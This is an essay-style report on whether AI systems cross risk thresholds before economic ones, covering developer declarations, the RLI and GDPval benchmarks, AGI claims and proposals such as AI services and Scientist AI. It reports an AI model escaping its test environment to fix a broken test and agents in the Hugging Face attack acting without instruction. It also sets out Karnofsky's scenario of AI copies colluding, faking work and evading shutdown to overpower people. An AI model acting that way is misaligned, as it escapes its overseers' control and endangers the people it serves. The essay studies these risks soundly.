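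Anthropic plans to let several outside organisations place evaluators inside the company. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that these evaluators would have access to systems and data comparable to employees' access. They could measure what the unreleased models do, but the public would still have to trust the evaluators. According to Globaïa, METR said of its own assessment that people have to rely on METR's judgment much more than would be ideal.

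## Which thresholds were crossed first in 2025 and 2026?

AI companies can withhold their strongest models, but they have publicly declared that several models reached a risk threshold. The declarations are dated, so researchers can compare them with the state of the economy at the time and with the same models' performance on paid work.

### The declarations and the economy

The table uses American unemployment figures from Hindustan Times' *US job growth sluggish in November; unemployment rate hits four-year high* (2025), The Tribune's *US nonfarm payrolls rise by 165,000 in October* (2026) and *US labour market regains ground as job growth surges* (2026). It also gives each model's score on the Remote Labor Index (RLI), which measures how often an AI agent completes a real freelance project at least as well as the professional who was paid for it.

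| Date | What the developer declared | The model's RLI score | US unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | OpenAI treats ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry, as a precaution | 1.25% | 4.4% (September) |
| February 2026 | OpenAI treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cyber, as a precaution | Not listed | 4.1–4.3% (from March) |
| June 2026 | Anthropic treats Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as CB-1, largely by default | 15.8% (Fable 5) | 4.1–4.3% |
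| September 2026 | OpenAI places GPT-6 Astra at Critical in cyber | Not listed | 4.2% |
| October 2026 | No new level | – | 4.1% |

An official who watched only unemployment would have had no warning of any of these declarations. The rate peaked at 4.6 per cent in November 2025, and when OpenAI declared its first Critical model, unemployment was lower than it had been a year earlier.

AI may even have held unemployment down. WSOC-TV's *US likely added a solid 90,000 jobs in November* (2026) attributes part of the recovery in blue-collar hiring to the data-centre boom. American factories added 101,000 jobs in the first ten months of 2026 and construction firms added 95,000, after both cut jobs in 2025.

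The unemployment rate is a blunt measure, though. Immigration has fallen and baby boomers are retiring, so fewer people are looking for work, and some economists think the rate could hold steady with almost no new jobs. AI could therefore reduce the demand for workers quite a lot before the rate rose. It could also harm one group while the total stayed flat. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) estimated from payroll records that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to other workers. Higher interest rates and earlier overhiring in technology may explain some of that fall.

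Other economic indicators moved much faster. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), corporate investment in AI more than doubled in 2025, the leading AI companies' revenue grew at historically fast rates, and generative AI reached about 53 per cent of the population within three years. The report values the benefit to American consumers at $172 billion a year, equivalent to a little over half a per cent of the country's output. A threshold based on investment or number of users might well have been crossed before some of the risk declarations. But people can use AI every day without it outperforming them at their jobs, and most executives in the survey mentioned earlier had seen no effect on productivity or employment.

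If AI is replacing workers, the freelance market should show it early, because clients can stop hiring without dismissing anyone. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance platform Upwork, found that demand was shifting between kinds of work and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. This doesn't look like a market in which AI has replaced people. But OpenAI has an interest in the finding, and large budgets for AI-related projects don't show how many other projects clients have stopped posting.

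### Two tests of paid work

Economic statistics lag behind AI capabilities, so tests of AI on paid work are a fairer comparison with the risk thresholds. The two best known, RLI and OpenAI's GDPval, give very different results.

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 projects from 358 Upwork freelancers, including architecture, video, audio, data analysis and product design. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost 200 dollars. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and three human evaluators decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's. The evaluators agree 94.4 per cent of the time.

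When RLI came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. Less than eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 8.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 per cent for Fable 5. Fable 5's result is about 38 projects, up from 6 for the best agent in October. The improvement is real, but its size is uncertain because there are so few projects. Fable 5's score is compatible with a true rate of roughly 12 to 21 per cent.

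Some of the gain came from more generous test conditions. The original tests allowed 30 dollars of computing per project, while Fable 5 was allowed 150 dollars and up to 24 hours. A second agent also criticised Fable 5's work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. This is a sensible way to find out what a model can do, but it makes the older scores look worse by comparison.

It also matters for definitions that require AI to be cheaper than people. If Fable 5 spent its full budget on every project, an acceptable deliverable would cost about 950 dollars on average, compared with an average price of 633 dollars for the professional's. Someone would also have to pick out the acceptable ones. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for this, which accepted 18.8 per cent of Opus 4.8's work. People accepted only 8.3 per cent, so more than half of what the judge accepted was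 not good enough.

GDPval, which OpenAI published in September 2025, tests AI models on work from 44 occupations, most of them office-based, including lawyers, accountants and nurse practitioners. Experienced professionals wrote tasks based on their own work, each requiring a product such as a legal brief or a spreadsheet. Other professionals compared the model's version with a human expert's without knowing which was which. The best model in the first round, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6 per cent of comparisons. By December 2025, OpenAI was reporting 70.9 per cent for GPT-5.2.

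On RLI, GPT-5.2 scored 2.5 per cent.

The gap exists mostly because the tests contain different kinds of work. A GDPval task usually comes with its context and requires producing one or two documents, which language models are good at. RLI projects often require a model to operate specialised software and keep a design consistent across many files. In early RLI tests, evaluators described 45.6 per cent of the failures as poor quality, including childlike drawings, and 35.7 per cent as incomplete. The companies that ran the tests also used different settings, but this could hardly explain a gap of nearly 70 points.

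Neither test comes close to covering the whole economy. RLI excludes physical work, work that requires talking to the client, and work whose results take months to judge. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on both tests to go along with real usefulness. But they point out that the tasks are well defined and self-contained, so even a very high score wouldn't show that AI could do a whole digital job. An accountant, for example, also has to find out what the client needs, notice that a file is missing, and remember what went wrong last year.

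### AGI and Critical in the same week

The two kinds of threshold came closest together in the first week of September 2026. OpenAI placed Astra at Critical on 1 September, and at the launch two days later Greg Brockman told reporters he thought AGI had arrived.

News reports differ on whether this was OpenAI's claim or Brockman's. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, writes that OpenAI says Astra likely marks the onset of AGI, and quotes the Charter's definition. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that OpenAI made no such formal claim in its launch materials. Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also says the company isn't officially calling Astra AGI.

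Brockman's wording supports the second account. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) quotes him: "For me personally, I do think we're there." *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) adds that Brockman left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "a very poorly defined term" a few days earlier. Brockman, OpenAI's president, was therefore giving a personal opinion, and the company formally declared only the risk threshold.

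The evidence OpenAI published for Astra doesn't settle whether it meets the Charter's definition either. TechRepublic noted that the launch materials omitted GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable work. They did include some tests of office work, and Business Standard lists three scores: 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer; 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam, which imitates everyday office work; and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, where a model has to automate a workflow with several steps. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks.

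The gap between Astra's 100 per cent on the test of attacking software and its 41.4 per cent on the test of office work may only mean that the first test was easier, so these scores don't establish that Astra is far better at attacking software. OpenAI also reports that Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, which is stronger evidence of its cyber skill.

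The most quoted evidence for AGI was Astra's score of 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games with no instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra got this score in a setup that preserved its private reasoning between moves. In the standard setup, where a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, Astra scored 62.7 per cent. ARC Prize, which runs the test, calls the results a major milestone but says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, which the real world often lacks.

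ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This is a cognitive threshold, so ARC Prize's caution doesn't contradict a claim about an economic one. A system could do most existing jobs after expensive training and still be slow to learn a new one.

Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, also called Astra AGI. But he had already said in March that AGI had been achieved, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*. Huang's date puts AGI about six months before OpenAI's Critical declaration, while Brockman's puts the two at the same time. Anyone who thinks AGI hasn't arrived has to conclude that Critical came first. People disagree far more about what AGI means than about what Astra can do.

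### The order depends on the measure

If the economic threshold is measured by what AI is doing in the economy, the risk thresholds were clearly crossed first. By September 2026, developers had declared models at High in biology, High in cyber and Critical in cyber, but there was no sign that AI was outperforming people across most paid work.

It is much less clear whether the declarations came before AI was *able* to do most computer-based work. On GDPval, AI matched or beat professionals in more than half of comparisons by December 2025. That was five months after the first High declaration in biology, two months before the first in cyber and nine months before Critical. On RLI, AI is still far from halfway. Judged by GDPval, AI may have reached something like an economic threshold between the biology and cyber declarations, but judged by RLI, every declaration came before that threshold.

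The risk side of the comparison is uncertain too. OpenAI made its declaration for ChatGPT agent as a precaution, and the laboratory trial of novices described earlier found no clear benefit from the leading models of that period. If the early declarations were premature, the first firm crossing of a risk threshold in the table may be Astra's, which came after a model reached GDPval's halfway point.

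Developers also write these thresholds and decide when their own models have reached them. Declaring that a model has reached a threshold can delay its release, as it did with Astra, so a company has a reason to avoid doing so. But the declaration also advertises how powerful the model is. An outside body with the same test results might have decided that the model reached the threshold on a different date.

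No catastrophe has followed any of these declarations, but the thresholds describe what a model could do without safeguards, not whether harm will occur. OpenAI gives only a small group of vetted users access to Astra's most dangerous cyber capabilities, so the lack of a disaster is weak evidence about what the model could do if others had access. It is evidence against any theory that catastrophe follows quickly once a company declares that a model has crossed a threshold.

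### Do useful and dangerous abilities rise together?

So far the comparison has used a handful of models. Researchers can also compare benchmark scores across many models to see whether models that are better at useful work are also better at dangerous things.

Ren, Basart and colleagues did something close to this in *Safetywashing* (2024). They collected dozens of language models' scores on ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and used principal component analysis to find the weighted average that best captured the differences between the models. This average explained about three quarters of the variation. They then checked how it correlated with scores on safety-related tests. One of these, WMDP, uses multiple-choice questions to measure knowledge that could help someone misuse biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. Models with more general ability tended to score much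 higher on it.

The models in that study are now old, and answering questions about a pathogen is much easier than making one. But newer evidence supports the same conclusion. Fable 5 nearly doubled the best RLI score. It uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic restricts because of its cyber skill. In this case, one training effort greatly increased both the ability to do paid work and the ability to cause harm.

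Progress on ordinary tasks also seems to be broad. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) used more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering over 6,000 tasks from American job descriptions. Most of the improvement was continuous and spread across many tasks, and there was little evidence that AI suddenly masters narrow groups of tasks. The study included only text-based tasks that a language model could attempt, so it can't show whether laboratory skills or 3D design improve at the same rate.

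In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), an analysis for Epoch AI, Burnham found a second factor, beyond general capability, that separated the Claude models from the rest. They were relatively good at agentic tasks and relatively weak at mathematics and vision. If agentic skill matters more for cyberattacks and vision matters more for work such as architecture, two developers whose models are equally capable overall could reach the economic and catastrophic-risk thresholds in opposite orders.

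Even a perfect correlation between economic and danger scores wouldn't determine which threshold is crossed first. Suppose a model with general ability $g$ scores $W = 10g$ on a test of work and $D = 10g + 20$ on a test of danger, and each threshold is a score of 60. The two scores have a correlation of 1, and the model reaches the danger threshold at $g = 4$ and the economic threshold at $g = 6$. If the danger score were $D = 10g - 20$ instead, the correlation would still be 1, but the model wouldn't reach the danger threshold until $g = 8$. Correlation measures whether two scores rise together, but not how far each one starts from its threshold.

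If the relationship in the first example held for every new model, officials could still use a lower work score as a trigger. But to choose that score, they would first have to measure both capabilities and decide what level is dangerous.

High correlations can also come from comparing very weak models with very strong ones. Suppose each score is general ability plus an independent quirk of the model, so that $W = g + e_W$ and $D = g + e_D$. If general ability has a standard deviation of $\sigma_g$ and each quirk has one of $\sigma_e$, the correlation between the scores is

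$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_g^2}{\sigma_g^2 + \sigma_e^2}.$$

With $\sigma_g = 10$ and $\sigma_e = 3$, the correlation is 0.92. General ability varies much less among the few leading models of a single year. If $\sigma_g$ were only 2 and the models' quirks varied as much as before, the correlation would fall to 0.31. The leading models cross thresholds first, so the lower figure is the relevant one for predicting which thresholds they will cross next.

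Growth rates have a similar problem. METR found that the time horizon of AI models, mostly on software tasks, doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. AISI's 2025 report gave a doubling time of roughly eight months for cyber tasks. Both organisations have since reported faster progress. These rates are close enough to suggest that the two skills have a common cause, which is unsurprising because hacking largely depends on understanding software.

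A horizon that starts at $h_0$ and doubles every $d$ months reaches a length $H$ after $d\log_2(H/h_0)$ months. If the software horizon starts at one hour and doubles every seven months, it would reach 40 hours, the length assumed here for automating most software work, after about 37 months. If the cyber horizon also starts at one hour but doubles every eight months, AI would be able to carry out a catastrophic cyberattack after 24 months if the attack required eight-hour tasks, or after about 59 months if it required 160-hour tasks. Nobody knows the right length for either threshold.

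Generalizing from software to all work is harder still. The Center for AI Safety found that success on RLI didn't fall as projects got longer. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art or coding that would take a person hours, yet fail at transcribing a short piece of music. A time horizon for all remote work therefore wouldn't mean much, and we can't forecast when AI will be able to do most of that work simply by extending the trend for software.

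Useful and dangerous tasks may also differ in how easily an AI system can check its own work. An agent attacking a server can usually check whether it got in, so it can retry until it succeeds. An agent designing an engagement ring has to judge whether a client would accept the design, and the failure of the Center for AI Safety's automated judge suggests that models are still bad at this. AI systems might therefore improve faster at cyberattacks than at most paid work, even if they kept improving at both. Self-checking would help less in biology, where a failed culture may take days to show and often doesn't reveal what went wrong.

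## Can AI transform the economy without being catastrophically dangerous?

AI's useful and dangerous abilities have mostly risen together so far, but developers may be able to separate them. They could build many specialised services instead of one all-purpose agent, or systems that have no goals of their own. People could limit the power they give to AI. Developers could also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, or restrict who can use the model.

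Most of these measures would make a catastrophe less likely but leave AI capable of causing one. People might live safely with a transformed economy, but AI would still have crossed the risk threshold, and their safety would depend on the precautions continuing to work.

### Many services in place of one agent

Eric Drexler thinks AI could automate nearly all work without anyone building an all-purpose agent. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes an economy of AI services that each do a bounded task, such as driving a car or translating a document. One service would develop new ones, so together they could eventually do anything an AGI could.

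Drexler argues that services would be easier to control. Engineers could test each component separately, limit the information it receives, and have competing systems look for faults in its work. Companies would also have little reason to build a riskier agent, because services would already supply what customers want, such as driving or translation. In *Import AI 441*, Clark (2026) credits Drexler with foreseeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first encounter powerful AI as a collection of improving services.

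Such an economy could still be dangerous. In a section called "The AI-services model brings ample risks", Drexler warns that services could help people with harmful aims and that groups of services might start to behave like an agent. He also thinks people will probably use services to build a dangerous agent unless others actively prevent it. Services that could do all of biological research could presumably help make a pathogen too. His proposal is therefore mainly a reason to expect less danger from a single AI system that pursues its own aims.

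Since Drexler wrote, companies have found it cheaper to train one general model and adapt it than to build a separate system for each task. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay that still accepts much of his model, illustrates this with invented prices. If automating each task costs a trillion dollars, companies will work through the tasks slowly, starting with the most profitable. Suppose instead that a general model costs 999 billion dollars and adapting it to each task costs one billion. The first task still costs a trillion, but the next hundred cost 100 billion in total instead of 100 trillion.

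Most services would then be modified copies of a few general models, and a flaw or dangerous skill in one of those models could appear in thousands of products. Companies have a reason to shrink the copies, because general models cost more to run. A small translation model might lose the original's information about viruses, but the original would still exist.

Drexler thinks events have supported him. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later essay in his series AI Prospects, he notes that developers now combine many components and use "agentic" systems mostly for defined tasks. He argues that a bounded task gives a system no reason to seek power, and that systems with opposing roles, such as critics and monitors, are unlikely to collude. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is evidence against the claim about bounded tasks, because OpenAI's agents were taking a defined test when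 hundreds of them worked together on something nobody had asked for. It is weaker evidence against the claim about opposing roles, because OpenAI had tried to keep the agents apart and had not set them to police one another.

### The pressure to remove people

Even if a services economy is possible, competition may push companies towards agents. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that an AI system that only advises people will lose to one that acts. Suppose an AI system takes an hour to prepare a decision and a person takes another hour to check it. A model ten times faster would cut the total from 120 minutes to 66, but removing the person as well would cut it to six. So as AI systems get faster, companies that keep a person checking decisions are at a greater disadvantage to those that don't.

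Gwern adds that agents should be more intelligent, because they can choose which data to study and which experiments to run. When humans and chess programs played as teams, the humans chose most of the moves at first. Later they picked from the program's suggestions, and by about 2007 the humans' mistakes were increasingly deciding the games.

Drexler replies that speed matters for missile defence and financial trading but much less for strategy. Governments take years to revise their nuclear plans, and those plans can still call for an immediate response. A system that could make an excellent decision could also offer a person several excellent options. This is a good reason to expect presidents and chief executives to keep their authority. The argument is less convincing for decisions in between, such as insurance claims and stock orders, where a human check costs money and a single mistake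 seldom costs much. People could keep formal control of strategy while AI made nearly all the decisions that carry it out.

In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a RAND report, Sytsma (2025) estimated how much growth a country might give up by refusing to let AI replace people. He simulated two scenarios from 2025 to 2045. AI only helps human workers in Tool World, while in Agent World it can replace them and companies can copy it. Agent World grew faster by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, and by a median of 2.6. Tool World grew only about 0.2 points faster than it would have without the new AI.

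As Sytsma acknowledges, part of this result comes from the definitions, because the number of people limits Tool World but not Agent World. He also assumes the agents are safe. Drexler's services belong in neither world, since they would replace workers without having open-ended goals. The figures therefore measure the value of replacing people, which may not require the kind of agent that worries safety researchers.

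The simulations suggest that one economic threshold, the growth of 30 per cent or so a year often used to define transformative AI, would be hard to cross safely. Growth in Agent World averaged only 4 to 6 per cent a year. Agent World's lead reached 25 points or more by 2045 when AI agents made up at least 90 per cent of the research workforce. In an economy like that, AI would almost certainly also do most AI research, which AI companies already treat as a danger.

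### Systems with no goals of their own

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and his colleagues think the danger comes from building agents at all. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), they propose a system called Scientist AI, which would explain observations, answer questions and state how uncertain it is, but would not act. It could speed up research and serve as a guardrail for AI agents by estimating how likely a proposed action is to cause harm.

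If this worked, it would remove the risk that the system itself attempts something catastrophic, but it would do less to prevent people from misusing the system. A system that modeled infection well enough to suggest a new drug might also answer an attacker's questions, unless its owner controlled who could use it.

It might be hard to build a system that is both very capable and free of goals. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that models become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. Its example is OpenAI's o1, which escaped its test environment to fix a broken test. Bengio and his colleagues could accept this, because they also blame current training methods and want to replace them. A harder problem for them is that a system may need to plan to answer a difficult question. Gwern suspects that a good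 enough planner could discover dangerous strategies even if its designers meant it only to give answers.

The economic benefits are also uncertain. A system that never acts can't do most jobs, so a person or an AI agent would have to carry out its suggestions. If people did this, the result would be something like Tool World. If AI agents did it with Scientist AI as a guardrail, the economy could grow much faster, but safety would depend on how often the guardrail missed a harmful action.

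### Limits on the power people give to AI

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people who worry about AGI often confuse capability with power. A model might be able to run an electricity grid, but it has no power over the grid until someone connects it. In their view, how much harm a system can do depends largely on the environment people build around it, so they reject the idea that AI will reach some level of capability at which people can no longer control it.

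*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, makes a similar distinction. It rates a system's capability separately from its autonomy and gives examples of the risks that come with each level of autonomy.

| Level of autonomy | Who does what | Examples of risks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool | A person controls the task and automates small parts of it | Loss of skills, disruption of established industries |
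| 2. Consultant | AI does substantial work, but only when a person asks | Too much trust, targeted manipulation |
| 3. Collaborator | People and AI set goals and work together as equals | Treating AI as human, rapid social change |
| 4. Expert | AI leads, and people give guidance or do smaller tasks | Mass loss of jobs |
| 5. Agent | AI works with full autonomy | Misaligned goals, concentration of power |

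The same model can be used at several levels of autonomy. A hospital might use it as a consultant that suggests treatments, and the main risk would be that tired doctors stop checking its suggestions. If the hospital let it prescribe and adjust treatment unsupervised, a flaw in its goals could hurt patients before anyone noticed.

Mass job loss appears at level 4, where people still guide the AI, and misaligned goals appear only at level 5. If that order is right, AI could transform the economy while people stay in charge. But the researchers chose these risks as examples and didn't test whether they arrive in that order. The attack on Hugging Face suggests that a system can act with more autonomy than its developer intended.

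Some definitions of AGI include autonomy. OpenAI's Charter requires "highly autonomous systems", so an economy run at level 4 might not meet its threshold, however much work AI did. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* likewise reserves "full" AGI for systems that need no oversight, and uses "tool AI" for competent systems over which people have guaranteed control. It illustrates why that control matters with an AGI that could run a research hospital but could also run an organised crime syndicate, hacking and blackmailing thousands of people at once.

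Narayanan and Kapoor are right that capability doesn't automatically bring power. Their argument is weaker if people give AI systems power because it is profitable, or if a system takes power that nobody gave it. Thousands of companies will decide separately how much to connect to AI systems, and some will be careless. But one company's mistake would leave everyone else's controls intact, so a catastrophe would require either an enormous mistake or many at once, which could happen if the companies all used versions of the same model.

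### Removing knowledge or restricting access

Developers can try to make a model less dangerous by leaving hazardous information out of its training data. *Deep Ignorance* (Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after filtering out biology text that could help someone build a weapon. The filtered models did much worse on tests of that knowledge, and the paper found no loss in unrelated abilities.

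They then tried to restore the knowledge through further training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text, roughly the length of 2,000 books. That is more than ten times the resistance that existing post-training safeguards provide. Unlike a refusal, filtering changes what the model can do, so it is one of the few methods that could keep a useful model below a risk threshold even if someone stole it.

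But when O'Brien and colleagues put the missing information in the prompt, the filtered models could use it. A model that can search the web may therefore find what its developer removed. The experiment also used small models and measured knowledge, so it doesn't show whether a much stronger model could work out the missing facts from ordinary biology. Filtering also reduces a model's economic value, because a model that knows little about dangerous viruses will be less useful to people developing vaccines. And it probably wouldn't work well for cyberattacks, because a developer could hardly remove the relevant skills from a model and still sell it for programming.

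Restricting access avoids that drawback. Anthropic released one model in two versions, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 with restricted access, and did the same with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. A company can use Fable for most kinds of office work, but Fable should give someone trying to attack a hospital's network much less help than Mythos would.

If Mythos is over a risk threshold, so is the model inside Fable, and Fable's safeguards only limit what its users can obtain. Still, Fable shows that a company can sell the economic benefits of a dangerous model widely while keeping its most dangerous uses away from most customers. This separation may be only temporary, like the head start it gives defenders.

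### A workforce large enough to defeat humanity

Holden Karnofsky argues that AI able to do most work would be extremely dangerous even if it were no cleverer than people. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on his blog Cold Takes, he asks what would happen if a huge number of human-level AI systems tried to overthrow humanity, without arguing that they would want to. The table lists the premises of his scenario.

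| Premise | Does it depend on misaligned goals? |
|---|---|
| AI can do any intellectual work that a person can do remotely | No |
| Running the AI costs far less than training it, so its owner can run hundreds of millions of copies | No |
| The copies earn money and make computing more efficient, so there are soon many more of them | No, since copies that served their owners would do this too |
| The copies try to overpower humanity | Yes, and Karnofsky assumes it for the sake of argument |
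| They cooperate with one another against people | Yes |
| They avoid shutdown, for example by recruiting human allies or faking their work on company servers | Yes, since obedient copies would let people shut them down |

Karnofsky gets the number of copies from estimates of computing power. He supposes that training the first such system takes $10^{30}$ operations and that running one copy takes $10^{14}$ operations a second. A year has about $3.15 \times 10^7$ seconds, so the computing used for training could instead run

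$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14} \times 3.15 \times 10^{7}} \approx 320\ \text{million}$$

copies for a year. That is about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the size of the American armed forces, including reserves.

The number of copies depends heavily on how much computing each one needs. If each needed 100 times as much, there would be about 3 million, enough to form an army but too few to rival humanity. Karnofsky expects the number to grow as the copies make money and buy more hardware, so starting with fewer might only delay the problem.

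The three premises that don't depend on misaligned goals are close to an economic definition of AGI, at least for work done on computers. If Karnofsky is right about what follows from them, AI that cheaply crossed that economic threshold would also be at or near a risk threshold. Misaligned goals would affect how likely the catastrophe was, but even without them, a government or company that controlled hundreds of millions of loyal AI copies could order them to seize power on its behalf.

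Karnofsky argues that AI copies could survive an attempt to switch off their servers by hiding or by persuading human allies to rent property for them, and that a modest amount of secure property could house a very large number of copies. He also expects companies to connect AI to robots and weapons because doing so is profitable. He thinks allowing only a few copies to exist might be more dangerous in some ways, because a copy that escaped would have little competition for computing power.

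He argues that rival companies' AI systems wouldn't keep one another in check if they preferred cooperating with each other to helping people. The assumption that they would cooperate is probably the weakest point in the scenario. Drexler would expect systems with different tasks and different developers to expose one another. That is more plausible if there are hundreds of independent models than if nearly every product is derived from three or four.

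Physical work is another obstacle. Copies that could do only office work would still need people to run power stations and make chips, so if they destroyed humanity, they would soon stop running. They would have to wait for capable robots or force people to keep working. Karnofsky's scenario includes both robot factories and human allies, but the need for robots suggests that AI might do most office work for some time before it could operate without people.

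### When losing the work is part of the danger

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could also lose control without any AI system trying to take it. According to the paper, governments, companies and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. If AI does the work instead, institutions have less reason to do what people want, and votes and consumer choices may lose much of their influence.

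Suppose, for example, that a government gets 80 per cent of its revenue from taxes on people's wages and spending. If a tenth of the population stops working and buying in protest, the government loses 8 per cent of its revenue. If taxes on automated companies grow until people supply only 10 per cent of revenue, the same protest costs the government 1 per cent. It can then ignore the protesters at little financial cost, even though the law and their anger are unchanged.

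Kulveit and colleagues think losing influence in one area would make people lose more of it in others. Companies that no longer needed workers could use their wealth to shape laws and public opinion, and those laws could speed up the replacement of workers. The researchers conclude that people could lose their influence permanently, which they count as an existential catastrophe. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, class mass unemployment and concentration of power as systemic risks, which can arise without any single AI system behaving badly. An episode of the Limitless Podcast discusses a related idea, the "intelligence curse". The name compares AI to oil wealth, which can free a government from depending on its citizens.

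If the argument for gradual disempowerment holds, economic displacement is one of the causes of the catastrophe. With a biological weapon, unemployment could at most be a sign that models had become capable, and banning AI from offices would not make the dangerous model any safer. Keeping people in work, however, would directly reduce the risk of gradual disempowerment. The slow adoption of AI, which makes economic figures a poor warning of other dangers, would also slow this one down. The risk depends on how much work AI actually does, because a model used only in a laboratory can't make a government independent of its taxpayers.

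Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move to tasks that AI hasn't yet automated, in which case institutions would still need them. That is plausible while such tasks exist, but not if AI can do the new tasks as well and as cheaply. People can also have influence without working. Pensioners, for example, vote in large numbers, and governments take care not to offend them. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, and nobody has seen a democracy in which almost everyone depended on income that the state or a few companies could withdraw.

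Broad ownership may be a better answer. If most people owned shares in the companies that used AI, or a public fund did so for them, they would still have income and some control after losing their jobs. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it has remained one while putting much of the money into a public fund. This suggests that the order of events matters, because people can demand a share of the wealth only while they still have bargaining power. After that, they would have to rely on the goodwill of whoever controls the AI.

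## Why do some forecasters use economic milestones and others reject them?

If people can bargain for a share of AI's wealth only while their work is still needed, they have good reason to ask how long that will be. To answer, forecasters must choose an event and predict its date. Many, including some who worry mainly about catastrophe, choose an event defined by economic growth or paid work.

Economic milestones have practical advantages. Governments publish output figures, so anyone can check whether a predicted change has happened. Historians have roughly estimated output going back thousands of years, so forecasters can compare a prediction with the past. Growth is also connected to things most people care about, such as income and military power, while a score on an AI benchmark may mean nothing to them.

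### Deciding where grants should go

Ajeya Cotra built the best-known forecast of transformative AI for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to reduce the risks from such AI. She defined transformative AI as AI that makes growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles in about two and a half years instead of 25. In Filan's interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she explains that she wanted to pick out AI that could be extremely good or bad for the world. A definition based on impact avoided arguments about whether AI would be one program or many, or whether it could love.

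She accepts that the definition isn't very concrete. As Kokotajlo quotes it, the AI only has to be able to cause the acceleration if people used it everywhere it would be profitable. Slow adoption therefore wouldn't delay the milestone. But the definition also gives up one of the main advantages of an economic milestone, which is that people can settle a forecast by looking up gross world product (GWP), because GWP reflects only the AI that people actually use.

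Cotra estimated how much computing it would take to train one model that would transform the economy if it were copied everywhere, and when somebody could afford it, so her dates didn't come from growth figures either. She started from a "virtual human" that could do remote work about as well, cheaply and quickly as a person. Her estimates of the computing required spanned about 22 orders of magnitude.

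Such a vague answer could still be useful, because Open Philanthropy mainly wanted to know whether transformative AI was reasonably likely within 10 to 20 years. If it was, the organisation would spend more on AI risk and could make specific bets about which companies would build it. If it was at least 30 years away, slower projects, such as working with high-school students, would look better. Misjudging the time between fast growth and danger by a few years would rarely change that choice.

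### Measuring how suddenly AI arrives

Paul Christiano instead used economic growth to describe how gradually AI would go from having a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one, a change researchers call takeoff. According to AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI experts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had called takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries and fast if it lasted minutes to days, but it was unclear what counted as takeoff.

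Under Christiano's test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 per cent a year, far above anything in modern world history, so a slow takeoff would give people several extraordinary years before the most extreme ones. AI Impacts checked whether slower doublings came before faster ones in the past. The apparent exceptions are thousands of years old, including one some time between 10,000 BC and 4,000 BC, and estimates for that period are very rough.

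The test was precise enough for Metaculus, a forecasting website, to base a question on it. But *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI could improve gradually and still fail the test, because AI's share of the economy would be too small to notice until shortly before it took over.

A simple version of that argument shows how fast is too fast. Suppose the rest of the economy produces 1 unit a year and doesn't grow, while AI's output, $a$, multiplies by $k$ every year. The first one-year doubling begins when

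$$1 + ka = 2(1+a), \quad\text{so}\quad a = \frac{1}{k-2}.$$

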